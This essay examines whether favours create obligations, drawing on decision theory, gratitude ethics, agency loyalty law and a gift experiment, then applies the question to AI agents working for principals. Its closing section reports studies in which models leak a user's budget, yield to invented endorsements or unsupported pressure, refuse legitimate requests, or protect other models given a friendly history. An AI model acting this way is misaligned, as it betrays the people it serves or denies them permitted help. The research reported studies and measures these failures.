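Decision theorists have made the disagreement more precise. In causal decision theory, A compares acts by their effects and treats everything its choice can't affect as fixed. Once A is in the city, that includes the rescue, so A compares 90 with 100 and keeps the money. In evidential decision theory, A compares acts by how good it would be to learn that it had chosen them. A already knows that it is safe, so learning that it had paid would only be bad news, and it again keeps the money. A driver who accurately predicts this will leave either kind of agent in the desert.

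*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that A should treat its decision as the output of a fixed procedure and ask which output would have the best results. B's prediction came from a model of that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the procedure and the model to two calculators doing the same sum on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer. So if A's procedure led to refusal, B's model would probably have given the same result, and B would have driven on. Even in the city, A compares 90p with 100(1 − p), and pays.

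Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same answer in a slightly different way. A policy assigns an act to everything A might observe, and A follows the policy with the highest expected payoff, judged from before it observed anything. On arriving in the city, A learns that B stopped, but it doesn't recalculate the expected payoffs with the rescue as a certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer to have the agent choose between policies, though they say this makes no difference in the problems they discuss.

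The question is therefore whether A should use its knowledge that it is already safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it should act as though it didn't know this. In the desert, A would gladly bind itself to pay. They say that if doing so would be rational, then so is predictably behaving as though it had, and this way A doesn't need to find a means of binding itself. They also argue that agents that would pay usually get the ride, unlike those that wouldn't.

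Schwarz defends the causal view in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a man who can avoid ruin by making a single payment of one dollar to a blackmailer. A functional decision theorist would refuse to pay because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz objects that the man is already being blackmailed, so he can no longer avoid it. A causal decision theorist can similarly argue that once A has left the desert, repaying has no effect on whether A gets out.

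Schwarz also disputes the appeal to results. The payers do better on average among all the travellers B meets, but among those who have reached the city, the payers have 90 and the others have 100. He makes this point about a puzzle with boxes of money that Yudkowsky and Soares consider equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

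One can also construct cases that reward the opposite disposition. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a demon who gives a million dollars only to people who would have taken the greedier option in an earlier puzzle. The equivalent in the desert is a driver who stops only for people who would cheat other drivers. A reader replied below the post that such drivers are rare, while people often trust others because of their character. That seems right, and it gives A a practical reason to become a payer. But this reason depends on which drivers A is likely to meet, and it doesn't show that paying in the city is rational.

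The functional theory also has a technical gap, because A has to imagine its decision procedure giving an output that, mathematically, it doesn't give. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of how to do this and call it their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption, so "if my procedure refused, B would have driven on" would be no better supported than its opposite.

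Someone building A could get it rescued without settling any of this. Schwarz suggests giving a causal agent different preferences. If A dislikes cheating its rescuer more than it values the 10 it would save, it will pay on causal grounds, and a perceptive driver can foresee this. The builder could instead fix A's conduct in advance. Schwarz says that an agent that has bound itself then carries out a plan when the time comes, without making a decision.

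### Which favours the argument covers

The ride in Parfit's story has an agreed price, so it isn't a favour in the sense that B's hour was. Gauthier's argument depends on that agreement because it starts from an assurance, and A never gave B one. The functional argument depends only on the prediction. If B asked for nothing but stopped only for travellers he predicted would give him 10 afterwards, the calculation would be the same.

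The prediction must also depend on what A would decide. Suppose B stops for anyone in work clothes, because nine out of ten such people have paid him in the past. His predictions are fairly accurate, but A would have got the ride by wearing work clothes whether or not it was going to pay. By the reasoning of Yudkowsky and Soares, B's prediction is merely correlated with A's decision, so A has no reason to pay.

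Many helpers would have helped without expecting a return, and the more likely that is, the weaker this reason for repaying becomes. Suppose B was certain to check A's calculation if it expected a return, and 80% likely to do so if it didn't. A can expect 3 − 1 = 2 if it is an agent that repays, and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if it isn't. With these payoffs, being a repayer benefits A only if B would be more than one and a half times as likely to help a repayer as a non-repayer.

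If B's favour didn't depend on a prediction of what A would do, this reason to repay disappears. An agent that doesn't repay gets the same gift and keeps what it would have given back. For an unwanted gift, the reasoning even favours refusing to repay. If B's gift is worth 0.5 to A and B hopes for a return that takes 1 from A, then an A known to repay loses 0.5 each time and attracts more such gifts. A would do better if others could predict that it won't repay gifts it didn't ask for.

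Hobbes treated free gifts separately from covenants. His law of gratitude requires the receiver to try to ensure that the giver has no reasonable cause to regret the gift. But he justifies the law by arguing that people would otherwise stop giving, which does not matter to a self-interested A at a last encounter.

The self-interested argument therefore works best when B helped only because it expected A to repay. If Hume was right that a benefactor's selfish motive weakens the obligation, A also owes B least in these cases. When B helped without expecting anything in return, only a moral reason could require A to repay.

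## Whether a favour creates a moral obligation

When A and B meet for the last time, B can no longer reward A, and nobody else will find out what A did, so any duty to repay has to rest on what B has already done. Many philosophers think it can, because they see B's help as itself a reason for A to help B, even if A gains nothing and could do just as much good by spending the hour elsewhere.

### Ross's duty of gratitude

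The philosopher W. D. Ross gave a classic statement of the view in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930). He argued that several kinds of fact can each give a person a duty, including a promise they made, a wrong they did, and a service somebody did for them. He called duties of this last kind duties of gratitude. All of these duties are "prima facie", meaning that a person should act on each one unless a more pressing duty conflicts with it.

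Ross argued against the theory that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible. He objected that it treats other people only as possible recipients of benefits, when they may also be our creditors, friends or benefactors. To separate the two views, he considered a choice between keeping a promise and doing equal good for someone to whom he had promised nothing, and said he would keep the promise.

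A could face a similar choice. B and D each ask A for an hour of checking, which would save each of them three hours, but A has only one hour to spare. If only the amount of good matters, A could help either one, but according to Ross, A should help B.

Ross didn't say how much more B's claim weighs, and he compared judging such conflicts to judging the beauty of a poem. Suppose, for example, that A treats each hour saved for B as equal to 1.5 hours saved for a stranger. B's three hours then count as 4.5, so A helps B unless D would save more than 4.5 hours. The 1.5 is arbitrary, since Ross's view requires only that the multiplier be above 1 and low enough that D's need, if serious, can outweigh the favour.

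Ross thought the duty to return services was as self-evident as an axiom of arithmetic. That won't persuade someone who has thought about it and disagrees, such as the philosopher William Godwin, who rejected gratitude as a reason for preferring one person to another. Ross's opponents can also explain why the duty seems obvious: repaying favours encourages others to do them. But at a last encounter A's repayment encourages nobody, so anyone who still thinks A should choose B over D needs a different explanation. Ross can say that A has a duty to repay B, whereas his opponents have to say that the preference for B is a useful habit misapplied to a case where it does no good.

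### Becker's fitting and proportionate return

The philosopher Lawrence Becker, who wrote a 1986 book on reciprocity, tried to give the duty a deeper basis. *What Is Reciprocity?* (Schmidtz, 2006) reports that Becker defines reciprocity as a disposition to repay benefits proportionately and to make up for any harm one has caused. Becker considers this a fundamental virtue with "presumptive authority" over many competing considerations, so A would need a strong reason to set it aside. He justifies it by what anyone needs to be a moral agent at all, including a kind of equilibrium that he links to reciprocity.

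Even if agents need a general practice of returning favours, one secret refusal by A would leave the practice intact. Becker treats the norm as binding in itself, so he wouldn't excuse A's refusal just because it does no damage. A critic could reply, as Parfit did to Gauthier, that a disposition can be worth having even if not every act it leads to is right.

It is also unclear what return would be proportionate. B gave up one hour and saved A three. If A aims to give B an equal benefit, one hour of checking is enough, since it would also save B three hours. If A aims to make an equal sacrifice, the answer depends on how much time each can spare. Suppose B had only two free hours that week and gave up one, while A has twenty. A would have to give up ten hours to match that share. The return must also be fitting, which means at least that B should regard it as a benefit. B has asked for a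 particular kind of help, so this condition is easy to meet.

Becker (1998) acknowledges in an encyclopedia entry that he holds a minority position. Most philosophers, he writes, regard reciprocity as a subsidiary principle that is unproblematic only when everyone takes part voluntarily. They also disagree about whether we must reciprocate every good we receive or only those we invite.

### Gifts that bind

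Sociologists and anthropologists have found similar beliefs in many societies. Alvin Gouldner (1960), in *La norma de reciprocidad*, suggested that every society has a norm requiring at least that people help, and not injure, those who have helped them. He distinguished this norm from the duties that come with a role, such as an employer's duty to pay wages to anyone it employs. An obligation to reciprocate arises only from what the other person has done.

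Gouldner thought the size of the debt depends on how badly the receiver needed the help, what resources the giver had, why the giver helped and how free the giver was to refuse. He also expected the norm of reciprocity to be stronger in some places than others. He reported that in the Philippines, if a man paid the doctor's bill of his compadre (a friend bound to him by godparenthood), the compadre had to help the man's eldest son get a government job.

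A norm like this could have saved the harvests of Hume's farmers. If the second farmer believes that he must return help, and the first farmer knows it, the first can safely help, and they both end with 2 instead of 0. For this reason Gouldner called the norm a "starting mechanism". He thought it also keeps relationships going, because returns only have to be roughly equal and people are often unsure who owes whom. In one custom from Pakistan and parts of India, a hostess gives departing wedding guests sweets and tells them that five are theirs in return for past gifts. She then adds a few that she calls her own, so the guests leave with something new to repay.

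In *The Gift*, the anthropologist Marcel Mauss (1925) studied gifts that are voluntary in theory but obligatory in practice. He described obligations to give, to receive and to repay, using customs from Polynesia, Melanesia and the American Northwest. He thought that people who accept a gift are debased until they repay it.

These findings concern what people believe they owe, and the belief could be widespread simply because it is useful. Mauss's obligation to receive is also a problem for the view that the duty to repay rests on consent. If custom forbids A to refuse B's gift, A's acceptance is poor evidence that A was willing to be in B's debt.

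### Conditions on the favour

Philosophers who believe in obligations of gratitude don't think every benefit creates one. The table lists four common conditions and what A would have to record to apply them.

| Condition | A benefit that fails it | What A would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| B meant to benefit A | B corrects a shared file for its own use, and A happens to profit | B's aim, and whether anyone forced B to help |
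| B bore some cost | B passes on a result that it had no use for, with no effort | What B gave up, as well as what A gained |
| B wronged nobody | B checks A's work in an hour that it had promised to C | Who bore the cost, and whether they agreed to it |
| A accepted the benefit, or would have | B rewrites A's work against A's wishes | Whether A asked, agreed, objected or was unable to answer |

An agent that follows one of the earlier models stores very little about a favour. The two-count estimate includes only whether B helped. Sen's balance includes what B's help saved A, but leaves out what B gave up and why.

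Philosophers dispute most of these conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude* explains. Most agree that the giver must have acted intentionally, and some add that the act must be voluntary, so that someone who helps at gunpoint is owed no gratitude. Success seems to matter less. If a person makes sacrifices to help you and bad luck ruins the attempt, you probably still owe them gratitude. Suppose B had spent its hour on A's calculation and found no mistake. Sen's balance would stay at zero because A saved no time, yet B would have given up as much as if it had found one, and for the same reason. To follow this view, A would have to record attempts as well as results.

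The cost condition may be too strict. McConnell describes a student whose instructor requires her to volunteer at a charity of her choice. The charity she picks seems to owe her gratitude, even though she had to volunteer somewhere. One can reply that she still met the condition, because she gave up the chance to help a different charity.

Some philosophers also think gratitude is due only for help that goes beyond duty. On this view, if checking A's calculation was simply B's job, A owes B nothing further. Ordinary people seem to disagree. In a survey reported in *The Concept of Gratitude in Philosophy and Psychology*, young people and adults thought gratitude was appropriate even when the helper was only doing a duty. The survey is better evidence of how people use the word "gratitude" than of what they owe.

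If B took the hour from C, A may owe C something instead, because C lost the time. B's later conduct can matter too. McConnell argues that a giver who then wrongs the receiver, for example by recklessly destroying the gift, may lose any claim to gratitude. An agent that keeps a running balance would subtract the harm from the favour, but on McConnell's view A would have to reconsider whether the favour still counts at all.

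### Debt and gratitude

Gratitude may lack three features of a financial debt. If B had lent A some money, both would know how much A owed, B could cancel the debt, and it would end once A paid.

A grateful person is usually fairly free to choose what to give back and when. Some philosophers think it ungrateful to repay a gift too soon, or with something too similar or too close in value, because the giver may take this as payment and feel that the receiver has rejected the gift. If A had done exactly one hour of checking for B the next morning, B might have been a little hurt.

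B can also tell A to forget about the hour, which would cancel a debt. But if B later gets into serious trouble, A may still have a special reason to help.

In his early lectures on ethics, Immanuel Kant held that a duty of gratitude never ends, because the benefactor acted first and anything the receiver does afterwards is only a response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a possible counterexample, in which someone helps a stranger and then discovers that the stranger once helped him. His help was also freely given and not a response to the earlier favour, so the two seem to be equal.

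Gratitude can also affect decisions when nobody is asking for a favour. Suppose a businessman learns that he is about to ruin a woman through fair and legal competition, and that she once made a great sacrifice for him. If he is grateful, he might stop marketing his products in her region. From a balance of favours he could work out how much help to give her, but not whether to go easy on her as a competitor.

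The multiplier from Ross's case can express part of the difference between debt and gratitude. If A merely owes B an hour, A counts B's hours at 1.5 until it has returned the hour, and at 1 afterwards. If A is grateful, the multiplier may stay above 1 even after A has returned the hour. A would then still choose B the next time B and D ask for the same hour, whereas without gratitude it could toss a coin.

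### Benefits nobody asked for

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a neighbourhood that sets up a public address system. You and 364 other adults are each assigned a day to play records, read the news and tell stories. You have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed the broadcasts, and after 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought that you don't have to take it, since you may have known that a year of this entertainment wasn't worth a day of your time. If your turn takes eight hours, each of the other 364 broadcasts would have to be worth about 1.3 minutes of your time to make up for those hours. He also objected more generally to giving people a benefit and then demanding something in return, such as giving someone a book and then taking their money to pay for it.

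Nozick was attacking a principle of fairness for joint schemes, and someone who thinks people can owe gratitude can agree with most of what he wrote. Being owed gratitude doesn't entitle anyone to seize payment, and the acceptance condition already excludes many benefits that people can't avoid. The philosopher A. John Simmons, who developed that condition in 1979, held that people accept a benefit only if they try to get it or take it willingly and knowingly, so hearing music through a wall would not be enough.

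Simmons also denied that people owe gratitude for benefits forced on them. He made an exception for people who would have wanted the help if not for an impairment such as drunkenness, mental disorder or ignorance. He also thought it matters who the giver is. A student might not want his once-abusive father to pay for college, though he would gladly take the money from anyone else. Simmons would say the student owes his father no gratitude, but McConnell thinks he may owe some, especially if he accepts the money.

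B's favour is hard to classify if A never asked for it. Once B has pointed out the mistake, A can't go back to not knowing about it. A will correct it, but that doesn't show that A was willing to be in B's debt. Simmons's exception may apply, because A didn't know about the mistake and would presumably have wanted to hear about it. But to apply it, A would have to estimate what it would have answered if B had offered to check the calculation. The philosopher Claudia Card suggests that givers may sometimes need to ask permission before doing a favour. If B had asked, A wouldn't have to estimate its answer.

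### Gifts meant to control

People sometimes do favours to gain a hold over the receiver. The philosopher Roslyn Weiss argues that someone who helps so that they can demand a return is really making a loan. Others think this motive reduces the gratitude due, perhaps to nothing. If they are all correct, the receiver owes the helper little or no gratitude, and has no loan to repay because they never agreed to one.

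A can't observe B's motive, and a skilful manipulator will appear generous, but B's later behaviour provides some evidence. McConnell (2023) agrees that something is wrong when a giver demands repayment. He thinks the original gift had strings attached and so never created a duty of gratitude. That doesn't seem true in every case, because B might have helped freely and demanded a return only when it became desperate. Weiss treats that case differently, since she thinks a later demand can itself make the favour look more like a loan.

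A's obligation therefore depends partly on how B asks. It may weaken if B says "You owe me an hour", but not if B asks "Could you check this for me?"

### Whether gratitude requires any definite act

Hardly any philosophers deny that A ought to be grateful, but several deny that A has an obligation to do anything in particular. A promise usually fixes what to do and by when, whereas a grateful person can choose how and when to return the favour. Tony Manela, who defends obligations of gratitude, replies that a grateful person loses this freedom when a benefactor in need makes a reasonable request. If B asks for an hour of help that it badly needs, A can't meet the obligation by sending a gift next year instead.

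Another objection is that B has no right to demand a return, although one would expect B to have that right if A were obliged to give one. As Card puts it, a benefactor deserves a return without having a right to one. Christopher Wellman concludes that gratitude is a virtue and never an obligation. On his account, A's refusal would be bad but would not break any duty.

Defenders of the obligation reply that B can hold A responsible without being able to demand the hour. Stephen Darwall thinks B may resent A's ingratitude, and Manela thinks B may reproach A if the ingratitude is bad enough. Adrienne Martin takes a middle position, arguing that a benefactor may urge gratitude but not demand it, and may feel let down by ingratitude but not resent it. In her view, debts of gratitude resemble duties owed to another person but are a distinct kind of relationship.

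Card and Wellman also argue that grateful acts must be spontaneous, and that nobody can be obliged to act spontaneously, any more than to laugh at a joke. But a person may have to force himself to leave his daughter's birthday party to help a benefactor in need, and finding it difficult doesn't seem to make him ungrateful. An obligation can also require an act without requiring a particular motive. Someone who keeps a promise for selfish reasons has still kept it, and A could likewise give B the hour it owes even if A would rather be doing something else.

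### B's request at the last encounter

If these replies succeed, the obligation is most definite when B is about to leave. A can normally choose how and when to return a favour, but here B has asked for a particular kind of help, and A will have no later opportunity. Secrecy doesn't weaken the obligation either. The philosopher A. D. M. Walker points out that a grateful person has reason to do a benefactor a good turn anonymously, because the aim is to benefit that person. So if B helped freely, in its own time, and A was glad of the correction, A should check B's calculation.

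The obligation can still give way to something more important. Helping B would save only three hours. If helping D would save ten hours and A can help only one of them, A should help D, because a multiplier of 1.5 raises B's three hours to only 4.5.

If A has two hours to spare, B's favour gives it no reason to turn D away. Schmidtz explains in *Varieties of Reciprocity* that reciprocity in its standard form is about how to respond to people who have done us a favour, and offers little guidance on when to make the first move. Ross's separate duty to do good could lead A to help D as well. A might believe that it owed B an hour and was giving D the other as a gift, but an onlooker who saw A help both would conclude that A was simply generous and that B's favour had made no difference. The onlooker could discover what A believed only when A had just one hour left to give.

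## Why favours should not count when deciding on someone else's behalf

If A's one remaining hour belongs to its principal, such as the engineering firm whose designs it checks, using it to repay a favour is harder to defend than if the hour were A's own. William Godwin thought repayment was indefensible even with one's own time.

### Godwin's argument against gratitude

In *An Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), Godwin imagined a fire in the palace of the archbishop and writer Fénelon. A rescuer can save either Fénelon or his chambermaid. Godwin thought the rescuer should save Fénelon, whose books would benefit thousands of readers. He added that the answer would be the same if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife, mother or benefactor.

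Godwin accepted that someone who freely does a favour deserves something for it. But he thought this was only because the favour is evidence of good character, and it is the same evidence whoever receives the favour, so the recipient owes no special debt. Suppose A prefers B to D because B helped A, while C prefers D to B because D helped C. Godwin argued that A and C can't both be right, since B can't be both better and worse than D.

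Ross could answer that A and C may both be right without disagreeing about who is the better person. If each had made a promise to a different agent, each should keep its own promise. Godwin would have rejected the comparison with promises, because he thought people should do what is most useful whether or not they have promised to. He and Ross disagree about whether A can have a reason to help B that C lacks when both know the same facts.

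Godwin held that people's property, time and strength are a trust they hold for mankind, so nobody may spend an hour on a friend merely because he is a friend. In effect, this means everyone always decides on somebody else's behalf. People who reject this view of their own time can still accept it for time that somebody else has actually entrusted to them.

### The duty of loyalty

Trustees, company directors and other agents owe their principals a legal duty of loyalty. The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a summary of US law, requires an agent to act loyally for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. It also bars the agent from accepting a material benefit from an outsider in connection with that work unless the principal knows the facts and consents.

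This duty holds even if Godwin is wrong about gratitude. A purchasing manager may owe a salesman a great deal for his help in a family emergency, but she can repay him only with her own money or time. She can't use an order that her employer would otherwise have placed elsewhere, just as she couldn't settle a private debt from the company's bank account.

The donation game shows why a principal needs such a rule. When A gives up an hour of its own, A loses 1 and B gains 3. When A gives B an hour of the firm's time, the firm loses 1, B gains 3 and A loses nothing. It was hard to explain why a self-interested A would repay B at a last encounter, but here A has no selfish reason to hold back. Even a faint wish to be even with B could be enough to make A repay the favour with the firm's time.

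If A repaid private favours in this way, B would also have a reason to do more of them. Suppose B does A a favour that takes five minutes, and A repays it with an hour of the firm's time, which saves B three hours. B gains almost three hours each time, and only the firm loses.

### Gifts at a client's expense

Malmendier and Schmidt (*You Owe Me*, 2017) tested whether people repay small gifts at somebody else's expense. Their 2012 working paper of the same title described the design and the first sessions, with 356 students in Munich. The published study involved 740 students, according to the American Economic Association's research summary (*You owe me*, 2017).

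Each group had a client, a buyer who chose one of two products for the client, and the two producers. Each product was a lottery that paid the client one of two amounts with equal probability. The buyer received 20 points a round to choose in the client's best interest, whichever product she picked. The producer she bought from got 16 points and the other got nothing.

At the start of each round, one of the producers received an extra point. It could keep the point or pass it on to the buyer, who then received two points. The producer had to decide before it saw either product, so the gift couldn't be a sign of quality. The gift came with no conditions, and the buyer couldn't refuse it. She then saw both products and chose between them.

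The design also removed any incentive to repay a gift, since the buyer's choice couldn't win her another gift or a good reputation. Participants were anonymous and changed partners after each of the 20 rounds. The producers and the client learned only their total earnings at the end, not which product the buyer had chosen. The second producer, like D, had no chance to give her anything.

When gifts were impossible, the buyers' choices matched their clients' own preferences 92% of the time, so the buyers understood the products. The table gives estimates from Malmendier and Schmidt's online appendix of how those choices changed when one producer could give a gift. Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in how often buyers chose that producer's product, compared with when gifts were impossible.

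| Average value to the client, compared with the other product | The producer gave | The producer kept the point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points better | +5 | −34.5 |
| The same | +39 | −20 |
| 2 points worse | +37 | −2 |
| 6 points worse | +27 | −8 |

The bottom row is the clearest case because the giver's product was worse for any client, cautious or daring. In the first sessions, 48.6% of buyers who had received a gift chose that product, compared with fewer than 10% when gifts were impossible. The published increase is smaller, at 27 points. If fewer than 10% still chose the product without gifts, at most 37% chose it after receiving one.

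Buyers also penalised producers who could have given a gift but didn't. When such a producer had the better product, buyers chose it 34.5 percentage points less often. In the first sessions, the rate fell from 91.7% to 55.6%. Each time a buyer turned down the better product, the client lost 2 points on average, although the client had done nothing to the buyer.

Giving was very profitable. Across all the products, passing on the point raised a producer's chance of a sale by 29 percentage points compared with when there were no gifts, while keeping it lowered the chance by 15. A sale was worth 16 points, so this difference of 44 percentage points meant that giving away 1 point raised a producer's expected earnings from sales by about 7 points.

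In another treatment, the buyer had no client and kept whatever the lottery paid. A gift still influenced her when the products were similar, but it no longer made her more likely to choose a product that was 6 points worse. So in return for a gift of 2 points, many buyers would give up 6 of a client's points but not 6 of their own.

There was also a limit to how much buyers would let the client lose. In some additional rounds, the giver's product was 16 points worse, and the published estimates imply that very few buyers chose it after receiving a gift.

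### What the buyers thought they were doing

The buyers knew how often they had chosen what the client wanted. At the end of the first sessions, Malmendier and Schmidt paid them for estimating this accurately. Their average estimate was 64.0%, and the true figure was 63.9%. They thought other buyers had done so less often, at 57.9%.

The buyers also knew why the producers gave gifts. On a scale where 1 meant full agreement, producers averaged 1.82 when asked whether they had wanted to influence the buyer, and buyers averaged 1.42 when asked whether this was the producers' motive. Many buyers still repaid the producers with the client's money, even though they owed them little or nothing if Hume and Weiss are right about calculated gifts.

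Malmendier and Schmidt take their results to support the theory, familiar from Mauss, that gifts create an obligation, but their questionnaire responses only partly support it. Among the 15 buyers who said gifts had strongly influenced them, about ten liked the giver better and eight thought the giver deserved the sale, but only three felt strongly obliged to buy.

Their own model describes this mixture of feelings as a bond. A gift makes the buyer care more about the giver, so she multiplies the giver's points by some number k. If she otherwise cares equally about the client and both producers, she buys the giver's product when

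16 × (k − 1) > the client's loss

For a loss of 6, k must be above 1.375, so the multiplier of 1.5 used to illustrate Ross's duty of gratitude would be enough. Someone who thinks that B deserves a modest preference for past help therefore has to explain why the same preference doesn't allow the buyer to cheat her client.

The model can also explain why buyers were more careful with their own money. Suppose a buyer values each of her own points five times as much as a point belonging to anyone else, including a client. She will then give up 6 of her own points only if k is above 2.875.

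Ross could say that by accepting a wage, the buyer promised to serve the client, and that this promise has its own weight. Suppose the promise multiplies the client's points by m. With k at 1.5, it rules out a 6-point loss to the client if m is above 1.33, but it rules out a 2-point loss only if m is above 4. However high m is, the buyer may still repay the gift at the client's expense if the loss is small enough.

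A duty of loyalty differs because it requires the buyer to give the gift no weight. The philosopher Joseph Raz called this an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The buyer can agree that the gift was kind and that she would like to repay it, but still ignore both facts when she compares the products.

### Disclosure, size limits and profit-sharing

Principals could try milder remedies than a ban, such as disclosure. In one treatment, the clients saw who could give, who did give and what the buyer chose, but could do nothing about it. Malmendier and Schmidt estimate that buyers who had received a gift then chose the giver's product 6.6 points less often than without disclosure, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For products that were 6 points worse, the estimated reduction was 20 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Disclosure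 may prevent some of the worst choices, but these results are too uncertain to rely on. When disclosure was combined with punishment, the estimated reductions were 7.7 points overall and 11.6 for the worst products, and neither was significant.

Another remedy is to limit the size of gifts, as California did when it capped what local officials could accept from one source at $420 a year. But when Malmendier and Schmidt tripled the gift to 6 points, buyers favoured the giver 13 percentage points less often than after the small gift (a 22% drop, according to the American Economic Association). The evidence that large gifts work less well is fairly weak, but there is no sign in this experiment that they work better.

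One possible reason is that buyers had come to expect the large gift, which 92% of producers gave in the first sessions, compared with 71.5% for the small one. An expected gift earns less goodwill. A large gift may also make it more obvious that the giver wants something, which could put the buyer on her guard.

Even an inefficient gift influenced buyers. In one treatment, the producer gave up twice as much as the buyer received, and the gift still raised the giver's chance of a sale by about 22 percentage points overall, though not when the giver's product was 6 points worse.

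*Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* also criticises limits on the size of gifts, arguing that people reciprocate largely unconsciously. It describes members of the Hare Krishna movement who handed flowers to airport passengers, refused to take them back and asked for donations. Even passengers who didn't want the flowers often donated. But the buyers in Munich could accurately estimate how far they had strayed from their clients' wishes, so lack of awareness can't be the whole explanation. Their awareness also means that telling people about the influence of gifts may not do much to reduce it.

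Clients could also offer the buyer a tenth of their profits. When they did, a gift no longer made her noticeably more likely to choose a product that was 6 points worse. But when clients chose not to share their profits, buyers who had received a gift picked that product 29 points more often than in the ordinary treatment. Buyers seem to have held this choice against the client, just as they penalised producers who kept the extra point, so a principal who relies on profit sharing has to pay the buyer every time.

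Schmidt prefers to keep gifts out of the decision, and told the American Economic Association that in certain domains "we should indeed abolish them". He asks his students not to give him any, in case a gift affects how he marks their work.

### AI agents that act for users

An AI agent usually has nothing of its own to repay a favour with. Its computing time and the confidential information it holds belong to the user or company it works for. If it chooses a more expensive seller because that seller once helped it, the user pays the difference.

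*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines loyalty in a way that would exclude private favours. Under this definition, a loyal agent must not disclose information that lets an outsider exploit its principal. It must also choose the option that the principal's authorised evidence supports, whatever else an outsider tells it. Unless the principal authorises it as evidence, a favour that an outsider once did for the agent can't change which option the agent should choose.

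They train agents to choose correctly with a score that also depends on the reasons an agent gives:

score = −1 + 1.5 × D + 0.5 × F

D is 1 if the agent chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. F, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which authorised evidence supports the agent's stated reasons. An agent that picks the right supplier scores 1 if its stated reasons are well supported and 0.5 if none are supported. So if A chose B because of a past favour, and said so, A would lose marks even if B was the best choice. The score can't detect a favour that A leaves out of its explanation.

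Huang and colleagues found that capable models do not automatically act in their users' interests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget while negotiating rent, and changed its financial recommendations in response to invented endorsements. The researchers' training method reduced leaks in small models by 31 to 44 percentage points and raised decision accuracy by up to 29 points.

An agent can also fail its principal by refusing too much. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in situations such as selling a used car. The seller asks for $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and wants to keep that secret. A disloyal agent tells the buyer her minimum, while an overcautious one refuses to summarise the seller's own notes for her.

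Nine of the 13 models failed in fewer than a fifth of the trials, and three failed in more than half. Those three rarely leaked anything and most often failed by refusing legitimate requests, which they did in 67% of trials on the main set of tasks. Li and Shi could make models more discreet or more helpful, but improving one tended to worsen the other. A rule against repaying favours could also make an agent less helpful if the agent learned from it to turn down every outsider who had ever been helpful.

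The outsiders in these tests used tactics such as flattery and false urgency, which differ from favours done long before the request. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested something closer to a gift. Nine models helped a human auditor estimate account balances for a fictional manufacturer. In each case the company gave two explanations for a $1.1 million gap, but its documents supported only one, so the correct estimate lay in the middle. The models found it in 371 of 432 trials.

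A partner at the audit firm or the client's finance chief then sent a message calling the estimate too high or too low, without giving evidence. Some of these messages contained a hint about the human auditor's career. The partner mentioned a coming round of promotions, and the finance chief mentioned a job at the client's company. Other messages contained a neutral remark of similar length, such as news of an office move.

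The models changed their estimates as requested less often after a career hint (52 of 1,484 trials) than after a neutral remark (194 of 1,484). When the finance chief hinted at a job, the models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 after a neutral remark. About three quarters of the fall in compliance came from two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, which had often given way to the partner after a neutral remark. Most of the others had seldom done so.

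This is encouraging for principals, but an offer is not a past favour. The auditor had received no favour to return, and the hints concerned the auditor's career rather than any benefit to the model. Codes of ethics for accountants also warn explicitly about job offers from clients. They are less definite about hints of promotion from a partner, and the models handled that case differently. OpenAI's three GPT-6 models escalated the partner's hint in 72% of trials, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. A favour from months ago may be even harder to recognise as a threat to loyalty, because whoever makes the request need not mention it.

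There is some evidence that a shared past can influence AI models. Researchers found in 2026 that models protected another model more when told the two had a friendlier history. A friendly history need not include favours, but it is closer to a past favour than an offer of future employment is.

### Favours done to the principal

A delegate that never returned favours could harm its principal. Suppose B works for a supplier and warns A about late deliveries sooner than it has to. Each warning takes an hour of the supplier's time and saves A's firm three. If A never does anything in return, B may stop. The condition from the repeated donation game applies to the two firms as it did to A and B, so A's firm gains by returning the help if such occasions recur with a probability of at least one third. If A refused out of loyalty to its firm, the firm would lose two hours on every exchange.

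The firm can therefore authorise A to repay favours that B did for the firm. This is consistent with A's duty of loyalty because it serves the firm's interest in receiving more warnings. Whether a favour should count depends on who received it and who would bear the burden of returning it.

| | A pays for the return | The firm pays for the return |
|---|---|---|
| **B helped A privately** | A may repay, if this doesn't affect its work | A may not repay unless the firm consents |
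| **B helped the firm** | A may repay, but the debt is not A's | A may repay within limits the firm has set |

For an AI agent with no resources of its own, the middle column is mostly empty. But some of the favours it receives only seem private. If A was working for the firm when B checked A's calculation, the three hours this saved belonged to the firm, so the firm received the favour even though B dealt only with A.

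The hour B spent helping A may also have belonged to someone else. If B used its employer's time without permission, it gave away something it had no right to give, and any favour owed in return may be owed to the employer. A would then be wrong to return the favour with a private service to B, such as a good reference. A needs to know whose time each of them was using before it can tell who owes whom.

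Permission to repay favours also needs limits. The firm might let A spend up to two hours a month on requests from a supplier that has helped the firm, but forbid A to consider past help when choosing a supplier, because a bad purchase could lose the firm far more than two hours. The firm could also have A record each favour under the supplier's name rather than B's. The record would then still apply after B stops working for the supplier, and B couldn't use it to get help for itself.

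This could let private favours back in, because A can nearly always argue that pleasing B will benefit the firm in the long run, and a human delegate may half believe it. That is a good reason for the firm to set the limits in advance, before A knows who will ask. In doubtful cases A can refer the request to the firm, as the models in Wang's experiment referred job offers to a senior colleague.

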